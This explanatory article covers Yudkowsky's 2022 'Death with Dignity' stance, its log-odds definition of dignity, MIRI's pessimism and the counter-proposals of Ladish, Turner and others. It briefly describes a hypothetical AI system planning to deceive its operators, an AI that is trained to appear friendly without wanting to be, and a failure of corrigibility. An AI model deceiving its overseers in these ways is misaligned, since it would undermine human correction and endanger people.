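# "Death with dignity": working to raise humanity's chances of surviving AI when survival looks unlikely

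## Where the idea came from and what it takes for granted

"Death with dignity" is an attitude toward work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, meant for people who expect that work to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, proposed it on 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI that he founded. Yudkowsky thought that AI would very probably kill everyone, and that people who agreed needed a goal other than victory. He suggested they aim for small improvements in humanity's odds of survival, which he called "dignity". Giving up does not count as dignity in this sense, because it does not improve the odds.

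Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The founders at first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, especially when it is more capable than they are. Nate Soares, the institute's other leading voice, was its executive director when Yudkowsky began to talk about dignity.

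MIRI's leaders expected a failure of alignment to be fatal. Yudkowsky (2022) explains why most fully in *AGI ruin*, a list of 43 reasons published two months after the dignity post. He argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, would not stop at the human level. Engineers would have to train it while it was still too weak to do great harm, then rely on its good behavior carrying over to conditions in which it could kill them. Engineering ordinarily advances through repeated failure, but a failure here would leave nobody to try again. One careful laboratory could not prevent the danger by holding back, because several others would have the same capability within about two years. Yudkowsky set a low standard for success and would have accepted a system that could do something decisive with less than an even chance of killing a billion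 people. Many researchers dispute this picture, but the dignity stance assumes it is roughly right.

### Odds, bits and the logistic curve

The proposal also needs a measure that distinguishes between very small chances. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds of survival are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one to the log-odds, a step called one bit.

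Suppose the probability of survival rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The odds almost exactly double, from 1:999 to 1:499, which is a gain of one bit. The same change is only a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly seems worth devoting a career to. About ten such doublings would raise the probability from 0.1% to 50%, and one more would raise it to 67%.

Probability plotted against log-odds gives the logistic curve, *p* = 1/(1 + 2^(−*x*)), where *x* is the log-odds in bits. The curve is a stretched S, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so it is about 250 times steeper at a probability of 50% than at 0.1%.

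Yudkowsky had used the curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI posted on its blog on 26 November 2017. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a startup that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr. Topaz, has no plan for attackers who might trick the drones into giving money away, and people at the company feel that security can wait until a prototype works. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to give him a few tips. Coral answers that she could try but could not succeed. Amber pleads that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would still be very valuable.

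Coral replies that progress along the logistic curve multiplies the odds of success, so hard work doesn't add a fixed number of percentage points. The odds against Mr. Topaz might start at 1,000,000:1. Very tactful advice might quintuple his chances and bring the odds to 200,000:1, but his chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If a project started with a 15% chance, Coral would gladly look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. To extend her example, the same fivefold increase in odds (about 2.3 bits) would lift that project to about 47%.

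Any probability can be rewritten as log-odds, so the curve itself is only mathematics. The substantive claim is that a given amount of good work raises a project's log-odds of success by roughly the same amount wherever the project starts. Coral offers this as a rule of thumb, saying there is "often" such a curve, and gives no data for it. Yudkowsky applied the rule to the survival of humanity, where data are even harder to get.

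Coral advises Amber to give up on what nobody can save, and perhaps to back another drone company whose founder has the right habits of mind. Humanity has no such alternative. In 2022 Yudkowsky instead used the same flat part of the curve as a reason to start measuring progress in bits.

The dialogue also assumes that caution takes time, which matters for AI. Coral estimates that a secure version of a novel system needs at least 50% more development time than a careless version, or two more years, whichever is less, and she calls this very optimistic. In Yudkowsky's picture of AI, the careful builder likewise needs extra years, and the next competitor is between three months and two years behind.

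### From a failed research program to the post

Pessimism at MIRI began before 2022. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, recalled a *Financial Times* report that Soares in 2014 saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares's estimate rose to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, but later fell again.

By the end of 2020, MIRI no longer had a plan of its own. In 2017 it had begun a new line of research, most of it unpublished, to find foundations for an AI that people could align. This research was meant to avoid relying on gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks through many small corrections. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), published that December, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to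 make it their main effort. He could not tell whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that progress looked too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

After the setback, MIRI remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals its research leadership had seen, and expected its next research directions to differ from those popular elsewhere. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old work, and Soares described the leadership as "regrouping". Many of them, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory, so they had lost confidence in a research program but had not yet drawn a conclusion about humanity's chances.

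In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions in an online chat with invited, mostly anonymous participants, and MIRI (2021) published an edited transcript on 11 November. One participant asked how he would reassign the researchers present if he were their dictator. Yudkowsky first answered that he did not know. The position looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. All he saw left was to hope for a miracle and prepare for one, and preparing probably meant "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline is the course of events he expected.

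Bensinger later explained that "miracle" here means a surprise that breaks one's model in a good direction, rather than an event of negligible probability. The reasoning in the chat depends on this meaning, because it holds that people who act competently in the world they expect, in which they lose, will be better placed if that expectation is wrong. Yudkowsky's example was a team of trusted people who could run sizable machine-learning projects without publishing them. He did not think such a team existed, and he thought any world that got a miracle would plausibly need one to use it.

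The phrase recurred in conversations MIRI published over the next few months. An unsigned compilation, *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, collects the passages, most of which use dignity to mean how competently people fail. One passage concerns researchers who try to train corrigibility, a willingness in an AI to let people correct it or switch it off. A respectable attempt would train the system in one domain and test it in another, more complicated one. Training directly on the test domain is less dignified. Seeing bad behavior in the test and going ahead anyway is worse, and never thinking to use separate domains is worse still. Everyone dies in each of these cases. None of the collected passages defines a unit of dignity, and until it had one, the word was mostly gallows humor that also ranked failures.

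In his post of 1 April 2022, whose headline announced that MIRI had a new "Death With Dignity" strategy, Yudkowsky argued that people in a nearly hopeless position should aim for gains they can really make and keep their beliefs accurate while doing so. He now measured dignity as a gain in humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, even if the chance rounds to 0% both before and after.

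### What was a joke and what was not

The post's date and headline left readers unsure how seriously to take it, and its ending made them less sure. There, an imaginary questioner asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters got that desperate. Just before this, he explains that he included the exchange to leave "an easy line of retreat" for people who might react badly to plain talk about doom. When the questioner asks which version to believe, Yudkowsky replies that they should work out what is true and let nothing else decide.

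Bensinger explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed, that as far as he knew only the title and that last answer were jokes. The title was a joke because neither a high p(doom) (one's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) nor a mental trick for staying motivated is a strategy. The rest of the post honestly stated Yudkowsky's views in his usual colloquial style and was not a preview of some future despair.

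He then addressed several possible readings of the headline. He accepted that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought humanity's chances very low and would act accordingly. But he said MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk from AI, did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity or hold any particular p(doom), and had not committed itself to staying pessimistic if the situation improved. The stance was therefore a personal proposal by MIRI's best-known member that was consistent with its leadership's pessimism.

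The "0%" in the post also caused confusion, but a literal zero wouldn't fit the post's definition of dignity. Doubling a zero chance leaves it at zero, and zero odds have no logarithm, so nobody could ever earn a bit. Yudkowsky gave no figure of his own. One commenter took the "0%" to mean a probability too low to estimate well, and low enough that a lot of progress might still leave it under 10%.

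Bensinger also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5%, and cited five numbers from a survey of his own: 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. These were answers to the survey's second question, which asked how likely people thought it was "that the overall value of the future will be drastically less" than was possible, because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". They are therefore not probabilities of extinction, though they are easy to mistake for them. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, put two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, between 3 and 26 May 2021, and 44 of them replied.

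Extinction would count under that wording, but so would a pleasant future that fell far short of what people could have had. One respondent complained of this ambiguity. Another, who had answered 96%, wrote that their answer might be more like 85% if the question excluded disasters that the people deploying the AI had not cared to prevent. Seventeen people at MIRI received the survey, but only five respondents gave MIRI as their affiliation, and Bensinger warned that these five might be gloomier or more hopeful than their colleagues. Their average answer was 80%, while the mean for all respondents was about 40% and the median was 30%.

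Even so, the numbers are relevant to who the dignity stance is for. Three of the five gave at least a 30% chance that things would not go wrong in this way. At around those odds, one bit adds about sixteen percentage points, so the gain is easy to see without a special unit. The most pessimistic gave 2%, which is low but does not round to zero. Because the question covered more than extinction, their estimates of bare survival may have been higher. Most of the colleagues who answered did not share Yudkowsky's outlook.

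All these estimates date from 2021 and 2022, and some people have since changed their views considerably. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a 2026 article in an AI news publication, reports that in January David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. The article itself describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved. MIRI's leaders stayed pessimistic about alignment research and went on to campaign for an international halt to building more capable AI.

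## The case for aiming at dignity

Yudkowsky's argument begins with a problem of motivation. In the LessWrong post, he wrote that people may find it hard to keep fighting when doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". That work might still be the most valuable thing they could do, because everyone's life is at stake. But few people can motivate themselves with a tiny chance of success, however much is at stake. They want a result they can expect to see, and survival isn't one for someone who expects extinction whatever they do.

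He therefore suggests that they attach their feelings to something they can achieve, which is making humanity's failure a little less bad. Because he defines dignity by the odds of survival, whatever earns dignity also makes survival more likely. By his account, a person can also succeed when humanity does not. In his whimsical scoring, anyone who helps humanity die with one more point of dignity dies with a hundred points of their own, even if the species behaves disgracefully.

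### A warning that managers ignore

The post's main example is the work of Chris Olah, a researcher who studies what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought that this work, at its 2022 pace, would at best lead to someone at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finding highly speculative signs that a system 20 days into training might be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what to do. The person who raised the alarm has no answer, because detecting a system that may be planning to kill you does not give you a way to build one that won't. The managers are not certain that the intention was really there, rival projects are close behind, and if the gloomy forecasts are right then nobody can do anything anyway, so they carry on, and the signal soon disappears.

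Everyone dies in this story, but Yudkowsky still counts Olah's work as a gain. Without Olah, probably nobody would even have tried to read the system's plans, which would be the least dignified ending. It would be better if people made a heroic effort to produce a warning but failed because the newest network had a slightly different format and they had no time to adapt their method. It would be better still if managers heard a warning and ignored it for reasonable-sounding reasons. The best of these endings is one in which DeepMind and Anthropic understand the danger well enough to stop, and Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world perhaps a year later.

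The ranking makes sense if survival needs several things to go right together. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity survives only if someone gives a warning, managers heed it, and somebody knows a safer way to build the system. If each independently has a 1% chance of happening, humanity's chance is one in a million. Work that raises the chance of a warning to 10% makes survival ten times as likely, a gain of more than three bits. Humanity would still usually die, often after managers ignored a warning.

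Yudkowsky judges MIRI's failed research in the same way. Nobody could know that alignment would prove too hard before anyone had seriously tried it, so somebody needed to try "in case that was all it took". The alternative he saw was to pick easy, irrelevant problems and enjoy an illusion of progress. Through the attempt, a few people also came to understand the difficulty and could explain, for instance, why, in his view, training an AI to appear friendly will not make it want to be friendly in conditions far from its training.

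Nobody can measure such small changes in humanity's chances, so people need another way to compare plans. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's aim but wanted a less gloomy name and mindset for it. One reader defended the original framing, arguing that people can sense which of two plans is more dignified even when they can't sense which is less likely to end in death. Each plan on its own looks like it has a 0% chance of success, but one may seem worth four units of dignity and the other three.

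The same reader called this the crux and conceded that the framing makes little sense to anyone who doubts it. Dignity also has to mean acting sanely and caring about the outcome, rather than the everyday sense of avoiding a fuss or trying not to look strange. Nobody has checked whether dignity in this sense tracks the odds of survival. It works well on the Olah example, where each ending contains everything good about the one below it, but it would help much less in choosing between, say, interpretability research and a campaign for regulation.

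### Changing the goal instead of the belief

There are other cures for despair, and a later LessWrong summary, *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, sorts them into three options: changing your psychology, your beliefs or your goals. According to the summary, people who see no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance. They might lie in bed all day, depressed, or spend their salary from a technology company on short-term pleasures.

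The summary describes three ways to stay motivated when survival looks unlikely. The first is to change one's psychology to work as hard for a tiny chance as for a good one, which the summary considers ideal but very difficult. The second is to change one's beliefs by persuading oneself that some available action makes survival likely, which the summary calls "hope". The third, Yudkowsky's option, is to change the goal from surviving the century to improving humanity's odds, because a person can make progress on the odds by any amount. The summary compares this to soldiers in a battle they will probably lose, who resolve to fight to their last breath rather than convince themselves that a miracle will save them.

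Either a new belief or a new goal may lead people away from the actions that would best serve survival. According to the summary, Yudkowsky thinks a new goal does less damage, because beliefs depend on one another. For example, a researcher who needs to believe in a method that will work only if AI companies slow down when asked might come to believe that they will. She would then expect more time than she has, see less need to persuade governments, and mislead everyone who relies on her forecasts. She would be unlikely to change her mind when shown contrary evidence, because she didn't base the belief on evidence.

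A new goal does better on the same test. Log-odds rise whenever probability rises, so if people know how each option would change humanity's chances, the best option for dignity is also the best for survival. The best option can differ between the two goals when results are uncertain, but someone with accurate beliefs can notice this and return to the original goal, while the researcher in the example has lost the information she would need to notice her mistake.

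The more serious risk is that people will do less. The summary likens the new goal to "Trying to Try", and a person who only aims to try may settle for an attempt that looks good. Yudkowsky's account of himself shows how this could happen. He fought hardest when he put the chance of survival around 50%, and burned himself out to some degree. By April 2022 he was taking some time partly off, and one of his reasons was "I've earned a lot of dignity already". That would be an odd reason if survival were the only goal, since past work does not make further work less useful.

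His other reason was that effort matters most where the logistic curve is steep. He was still reasoning about the probability of survival, because anyone who valued bits for their own sake would value them equally everywhere on the curve. He seems to use dignity to stay motivated and probability to decide how hard to work. This is sensible, and it keeps survival as his ultimate goal.

When an imaginary questioner asks whether dying with dignity means accepting defeat, Yudkowsky replies "Don't be ridiculous". He regrets the death of his planet and thinks it beneath his dignity to pretend that he doesn't. Anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity, as long as they do not deceive themselves about the probable outcome.

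However, the summary's three options omit hope that doesn't depend on a false belief. Ladish argues that people can stay hopeful while acknowledging grim probabilities. He reports that thinking about a glorious future helps him get up each morning to work, and he has changed neither his estimate nor his goal. The argument for dignity is strong against self-deception, but it doesn't show that aiming at dignity is better than every other honest way of staying motivated.

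### Comfortable improbabilities

Much of the post is an answer to people who would rather change their beliefs. Its imaginary questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and has heard good arguments that the scheme is almost certainly doomed. The questioner wants to act as though it will work anyway, because everyone is dead if it can't. This can sound like careful reasoning about expected value. Nothing anyone does matters in the futures that are lost regardless, so it seems sensible to plan only for those in which the scheme is feasible.

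Yudkowsky answers that people who adopt one "comfortable improbability", his name for an unlikely assumption made because a plan has no chance without it, in practice go on to adopt more. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true and may as well assume that it isn't. Suppose someone assumes that the leading companies will slow down, then that AI will improve only gradually, and then that today's training methods will still work on far more capable systems. If each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being true, all three hold in only 0.1% of possible futures. A plan that raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points in those futures, and does nothing in the rest, raises it by only 0.02 points overall. Someone who ignores the other 99.9% of futures overestimates the plan's benefit by a factor of a thousand.

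The plan would be worth 2 points if it relied on only one of the assumptions, and 0.2 if it relied on two. Dull work that requires no special luck and adds 0.1 points is worse than either of these versions, but five times better than the plan with three assumptions. Betting on a single improbable assumption can therefore be reasonable.

Yudkowsky comes close to granting this. He writes that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to make "exactly one of them, ever". The right limit depends on the probabilities and on what else people could do, so it isn't necessarily one. A strict limit may still be useful because, according to Yudkowsky, people who reason this way usually don't notice when they have made another assumption.

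The example also depends on treating the three pieces of luck as unrelated. If the first coming true made each of the others 50% likely, all three would hold in 2.5% of futures and the plan would be worth half a percentage point. Pessimists can make the same mistake when they multiply the chances of clearing related obstacles. The plan may also do harm where its assumptions fail. If the three pieces of luck are unrelated, a loss of only 0.03 points in those futures would make the plan worse than doing nothing. Yudkowsky thinks that such desperate schemes are usually harmful, and that they draw resources away from people working on the situation as it is.

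He would also reduce the 20 points. He argues that in a complicated and untested field, a plan that seems sure to work in theory, even to him, has perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. He expects alignment to be like rocket prototyping or computer security, but worse, because engineers can't fully test their work against the forces that will break it.

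He gives no data for these discounts. Some discount is plausible, since a plan with ten independent parts, each 90% reliable, works only about 35% of the time. Discounts this large are harder to accept, because early research often looks less than 40% likely to work. A rule that set all such chances to zero would leave little reason to try anything new, including the research MIRI itself attempted.

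People who work against long odds have to count on something, so they need a way to tell a comfortable improbability from an acceptable long shot. Ladish contrasts comfortable improbabilities with "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to happen in time. Interpretability can be an acceptable long shot. A researcher can try to read a network's plans because humanity may well need that ability to survive, while fully expecting managers to ignore the result. The work becomes a problem when the researcher has to believe that the managers will listen.

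Bensinger made a similar distinction in a comment on the post. In his reading, the best ideas look likely to work in many different situations. An idea that doesn't meet that standard should require only one miracle, and that miracle should be unusually likely.

### What the surviving worlds look like

Yudkowsky considers the arithmetic secondary. His most fundamental objection is that the futures in which humanity survives don't look like the ones the schemer imagines. In his model of the world, humanity dies, so if it survives, the most likely explanation is what he calls a miracle, a good surprise that the model didn't predict. He can't say where the model will turn out to be wrong, because he would already have corrected any error he knew about. But people can keep the resources and clear judgment to exploit a good surprise, whatever form it takes.

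As a rough illustration of the advantage of general preparation, suppose there are twenty possible lucky surprises, each with an independent 0.1% chance of happening. A group that has prepared for only one of them can benefit in 0.1% of futures, while a group that could use any of them can benefit in about 2%, or twenty times as often. General preparation would still be better even if it made the second group only a quarter as good at exploiting each surprise. Real surprises do not come in a list of twenty, and nobody can prepare equally for all of them, but the example explains why Yudkowsky thinks the schemers have given up the futures in which help might arrive.

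People also need accurate beliefs to recognize the surprise when it comes. Someone who is sure that an existing method will save humanity has little reason to notice a better one. One reader who replied to Ladish compared the most promising plans to programmers tidying up their code when they don't know where the bugs are. Another thought that people who had faced the likelihood of death early would be less likely to panic when AGI was close and calm decisions mattered most. This is a reasonable guess, but the reader admitted to knowing "basically nothing about psychology".

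Bensinger proposed preparing more actively by thinking through the more plausible miracles, working out what evidence would show that one was happening, and deciding how to respond. Like Yudkowsky in the 2021 chat, he also wanted capable teams in place before they were needed, such as an organization already excellent at running machine-learning experiments. People could do all this without believing that a miracle was coming, and a good team would be useful for more than one kind of miracle.

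Yudkowsky warns against taking comfort in the possibility of a miracle. Surprises in difficult engineering are mostly bad. When someone is fundamentally wrong about rocketry, the prototype usually explodes even earlier than they feared, rather than landing on target with half the expected fuel. He also doesn't expect frightened people to suddenly become reasonable and careful. He says enough dignity could in principle add up to survival, but readers should not set their hearts on it. He expects a handful of projects to contribute a few bits of dignity each, more bad news to make the situation look even worse, and then everyone to die.

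His picture of the surviving worlds depends, though, on which part of his model is wrong. If alignment is as hard as he thinks and an unforeseen discovery makes it possible, the people who understood the difficulty will be best placed to use that discovery. If alignment is easier than he thinks, ordinary companies might succeed by fixing problems as they arise, and most of the people responsible would be optimists who never shared his premises. Nobody can check which kind of future is more common. This objection weakens his prediction more than his advice to stay accurate, because accurate beliefs would do no harm if the problem proved easy and could be decisive if it proved hard.

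### Speaking plainly

Yudkowsky applies the same standard to what people tell each other. His questioner suggests hiding the danger to keep everyone calm, or exaggerating the hope to raise resources. He replies that if good people were liars, their words would carry no information and they could not coordinate with others or among themselves. The harm would be greatest if an unexpected hope appeared. The liars would then need everyone to understand the true situation and act on it, but after years of deception nobody would have reason to believe them. He also doubts that people who deceive others for their own good tend to stay honest with themselves.

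One commenter objected that someone who mostly tells the truth, and whose listeners know this, still conveys information. The commenter is right, so Yudkowsky's claim about information is too strong. But the questioner's plan still fails, because listeners would have learned to distrust the speaker about humanity's chances, which is the subject on which the speaker needed their trust.

Telling the truth might also do harm, since some people who come to believe the situation is hopeless may despair or do something desperate. Yudkowsky accepts this risk. He writes that he tried for a while to avoid panicking people, that it didn't particularly work, and that by 2022 no plans remained for their panic to disrupt. He also thinks that in the last futures with any real chance of survival, people survived partly because they talked about the danger. Still, he advises anyone who must break down to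 do it in private or with a trusted friend, because people who scream about doom in the streets teach others to associate a true belief with a loss of self-control.

There is little evidence of what plain talk achieved. A commenter who had talked with newcomers to the field would not have been surprised if most people who took up alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of the post. Most of these newcomers said they hadn't realized how dire things looked, or had thought MIRI was dealing with it. We can't tell from these conversations how many people the post drove away, but they suggest that some capable people had stayed out of the field because nobody had told them how badly the work was going.

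The post's April Fools' ending fits poorly with this case for candor, because it comes close to the calming lie Yudkowsky has just rejected. He expects people drawn to more comforting views to be happier, more productive and less disruptive if they keep those views.

MIRI stayed candid after dropping the rest of its 2022 outlook. In the post, Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen in the end to the people who understood the danger, and he valued honesty mainly as a way to preserve trust in case an unforeseen chance appeared. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI still called this kind of honesty "a good default", but it now treated communication as a means to its policy goals. It hoped that candid talk would get its ideas taken seriously in public debate, and it expected honesty to help change what governments did.

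## Other ways to keep working against long odds

Ladish and the alignment researcher Alex Turner both replied to Yudkowsky in April 2022, and a commenter called AI_WAIFU replied under his post. All three accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that survival was unlikely, but they disagreed with him about the attitude people should take toward those odds.

### Playing to one's outs

Ladish took his alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. When he and Eli Rose were discussing the dignity post, Rose described how good Magic players approach games they are losing. A player who is far enough behind will almost always lose if she gives in to the temptation to limit the damage. She should instead work out what could still let her win, such as drawing a certain card or her opponent failing to draw one. These possibilities are called her outs, and she plays as though one of them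 will come, however unlikely.

Suppose she has one draw left before her opponent can defeat her. The opponent has five life points, and two of the forty cards left in her deck would deal three points of damage. If she holds her creatures back to defend, she keeps more of them, but neither card can win the game. If she attacks, she loses all her creatures but brings the opponent down to three points, which gives her a 5% chance of drawing a card that wins. The attack leaves her far worse off in the other 95% of cases, but in a card game a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one.

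Ladish thinks Yudkowsky was already proposing this strategy and that only the mindset differs. When he searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their own lives. The phrase made him picture a peaceful patient who has stopped fighting. By contrast, his Magic player is careful and engaged. She knows she will probably lose, but she keeps trying to win until the game is over.

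Nobody knows what humanity's outs are, so Ladish expects people to spend much of their time looking for them. They might search for alignment methods, recruit exceptional researchers or find policies that give people more time. In the comments he admitted that he knew of no outs and was working on things that an out might require. This is consistent with his distinction between comfortable improbabilities and things that have to work, because a person can work on what almost any successful plan would need before anyone has found the plan. Someone who can't find an out should keep looking rather than settle for the nearest thing to one.

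In the discussion below *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Joe Collman objected that people working on AI, unlike Magic players, can never know their outs. They may mistake something for an out, and they may think of only a small share of the outs that exist. If they stake everything on the outs they think they see, they may ruin the ones they have missed, while feeling that they are playing well. Collman's example was a person who sees buying time as the only out and accepts a plan with terrible side effects. A person can make this mistake just by forgetting to ask whether anyone else has a better idea. Collman guessed that Yudkowsky chose the word "dignity" because it suggests caution.

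Ladish replied that finding outs is the same challenge as increasing dignity, since people who don't know how they could win will probably lose whichever term they use. He also thought too few people were trying to make good plans, which worried him more than the chance that some would make dangerous ones. One leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of plans was hurting their motivation.

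Another reader saw a problem with the advice even in the card game. Sometimes the best out is that the position isn't as bad as it looks, and then ordinary good play beats any special plan. In the example above, suppose there is a 20% chance that the player has overestimated her opponent's hand, and that a careful defense would then win half the time. Defending gives her a 10% chance of winning, twice her chance with the attack that looked like her only hope. Yudkowsky thinks humanity is in a similar position, because he expects any rescue to come through an error in his own model. The reader concluded that people should play to their outs only when they are extremely sure they know what all of them are. That turns the advice mostly into "learn more about the game", and the reader would drop the slogan.

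Losses also differ in size outside a game. One commenter imagined a drastic and expensive action that improves humanity's chances. An improvement of 2% might justify a great deal of pain, but an improvement of only 0.02% might not. Someone who aims only to win would take the action in either case if nothing better was available. Ladish wrote that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, but the commenter thought this missed the point, because when every plan has a tiny chance, the plans with the highest chance might still be drastic ones.

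The last major objection came from a reader who thought a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would produce "a bunch of random stuff that is often at cross-purposes". For example, one person might join a careful AI company to help it finish first, while another campaigns to close every such company. Each could be playing well by their own judgment and still cancel the other's work. Pursuing dignity doesn't settle how a hundred people should divide up the work either. But one commenter read Yudkowsky as favoring work that does no harm when its assumptions fail, and a hundred people doing such work are less likely to damage each other's chances.

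These objections count more against the slogan than against Ladish's own practice of looking for outs and working on what they would need. He was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, somewhat confident that his version helped people like him, and not very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's in general. One reader suggested using the two approaches at different times. This reader had needed a period of mourning and acceptance, in October 2017 by their account, but didn't think mourning was the right mood for getting through daily tasks. Someone who has already absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings against self-deception might work better by thinking about outs.

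### Refusing the goal

In the top-voted comment on Yudkowsky's post, which opens with an obscenity, AI_WAIFU argued that trying to help humanity die with dignity is emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds and whatever the best course of action. If humanity survives, AI_WAIFU did not want to look back on having settled for this goal. AI_WAIFU also argued that people have to persuade the more primitive part of their brain to spend its energy, which requires a prize it wants, such as "a catgirl volcano lair".

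In the comment, AI_WAIFU also argued that the dignity post betrayed the spirit of Yudkowsky's own *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction whose hero refuses to accept defeat. Other readers argued over whether fictional heroes are evidence of anything, since authors choose who wins. One replied that Yudkowsky had designed his hero to show how a rational person ought to behave, so readers could fairly treat the character as an argument. That is reasonable, but a stubborn hero's victory in a story doesn't show that stubbornness improves the odds.

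AI_WAIFU planned to think carefully about the next move, put on some rousing anime music and get to work. In at least one possible future, a version of AI_WAIFU would then look back on having risen to the challenge. A person can work for the sake of the future in which they succeed without falsely believing that it is likely.

One reader answered with a story about a man who decides early in life to build a time machine because success would be immensely valuable. The evidence turns against him, but he thinks the stakes are too high for pessimism and can't bring himself to give up. He ends up making plans that work only if time travel is possible. He might have invented flying cars if he had aimed lower. The reader compared Yudkowsky to someone telling people where the front line really is, so that they stop sending bombers deep behind enemy air defenses and wondering why they never hit anything.

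Bensinger said he loved both the comment and the post. He believed Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and that either attitude goes wrong if people take it too far. He thought the dispute was about psychology rather than p(doom). Although he was Yudkowsky's colleague, he did not recommend the dignity framing to everyone doing good work on humanity's long-term future, because he expected people to respond to it differently. He advised people to try several attitudes and keep the ones that worked for them.

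Bensinger's advice is sensible about motivation, since people can tell within a few weeks whether an attitude helps them work. It is much harder for them to notice that the attitude is distorting their beliefs, because a comforting mistake feels the same as a correct belief. Someone who follows the advice may therefore be biased toward energizing attitudes. They would need an outside check for distorted beliefs, such as a colleague who regularly asks what their plan assumes.

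### Separating mood from the odds

In *Emotionally Confronting a Probably-Doomed World: Against Motivation Via Dignity Points*, Turner questioned whether a grim forecast has to bring a grim mood. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a collection of advice on facing AI risk, reports his argument that people should uncouple their emotions from the probability of doom and stop imagining that they are living in a tragedy. They can assess the situation and then do what makes the most sense and what makes them strongest and happiest. Turner granted that the expected future was horrible but asked "where is the ideal-agency theorem which says I must be downtrodden and glum", meaning that nothing in the theory of rational choice requires it.

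If Turner is right, dignity points address a problem that people don't need to have, which is a mood that depends on the odds. Someone without that problem can aim directly at survival.

Yudkowsky had argued in an older essay, *Feeling Rational*, that it is rational to grieve over terrible things, and he refused to look for silver linings to escape his sadness. Turner's position is closer to this than it sounds, because Turner denied only that grief is a compulsory response to a terrible forecast, and grief can still be a reasonable one.

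Yudkowsky also came to share some of Turner's impatience with tragedy. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he complains about journalists who want a story about whether he is going insane, because to them only personality is real. He argues that people can refuse that pattern in their own lives and let the story be about humanity and galaxies, much as a sentence made of words can be about snow. This attitude fits awkwardly with his whimsical 2022 scoring system, in which individuals collect their own dignity points.

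Duncan Sabien's *A Way to Be Okay* also proposes a substitute goal, but a more personal one. It defines victory as having done the best you could with what you had. Scammell and DivineMango call the idea Stoic-flavored. Extinction would still be a tragedy, but it could not damage the core sense of self of someone who judged themselves this way. Sabien's standard is easier to apply than Yudkowsky's, since people know more about their own efforts than about humanity's log-odds. But it also counts a person as fully successful if they try hard at something useless, provided they couldn't have known better.

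One LessWrong member thought Yudkowsky and Sabien had both missed a more basic point, that a person can be at peace and work hard while believing that nothing they do will matter. The writer pointed to the survival modes of many video games, where the difficulty rises until the player dies, yet people still play hard and enjoy themselves. The writer conceded that these games show players their progress, such as how long they lasted, and that redefining success as dignity copies this feature. But the writer attributed their own calm to no longer craving a different future, rather than to keeping score or pushing doom out of mind. The reasoning part of their mind still looked for the most useful work.

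The same writer describes an early match in *Zero-K*, a strategy game. The enemy had destroyed the writer's army, and the writer could build only boxes of dirt. The writer fought on without expecting to recover. Then the opponent grew careless, and eventually an army of dirt boxes overran the enemy base. The writer was wrong to think the position hopeless, so the story doesn't show that people can work well when it really is. Persistence also tends to succeed against human players because they get bored.

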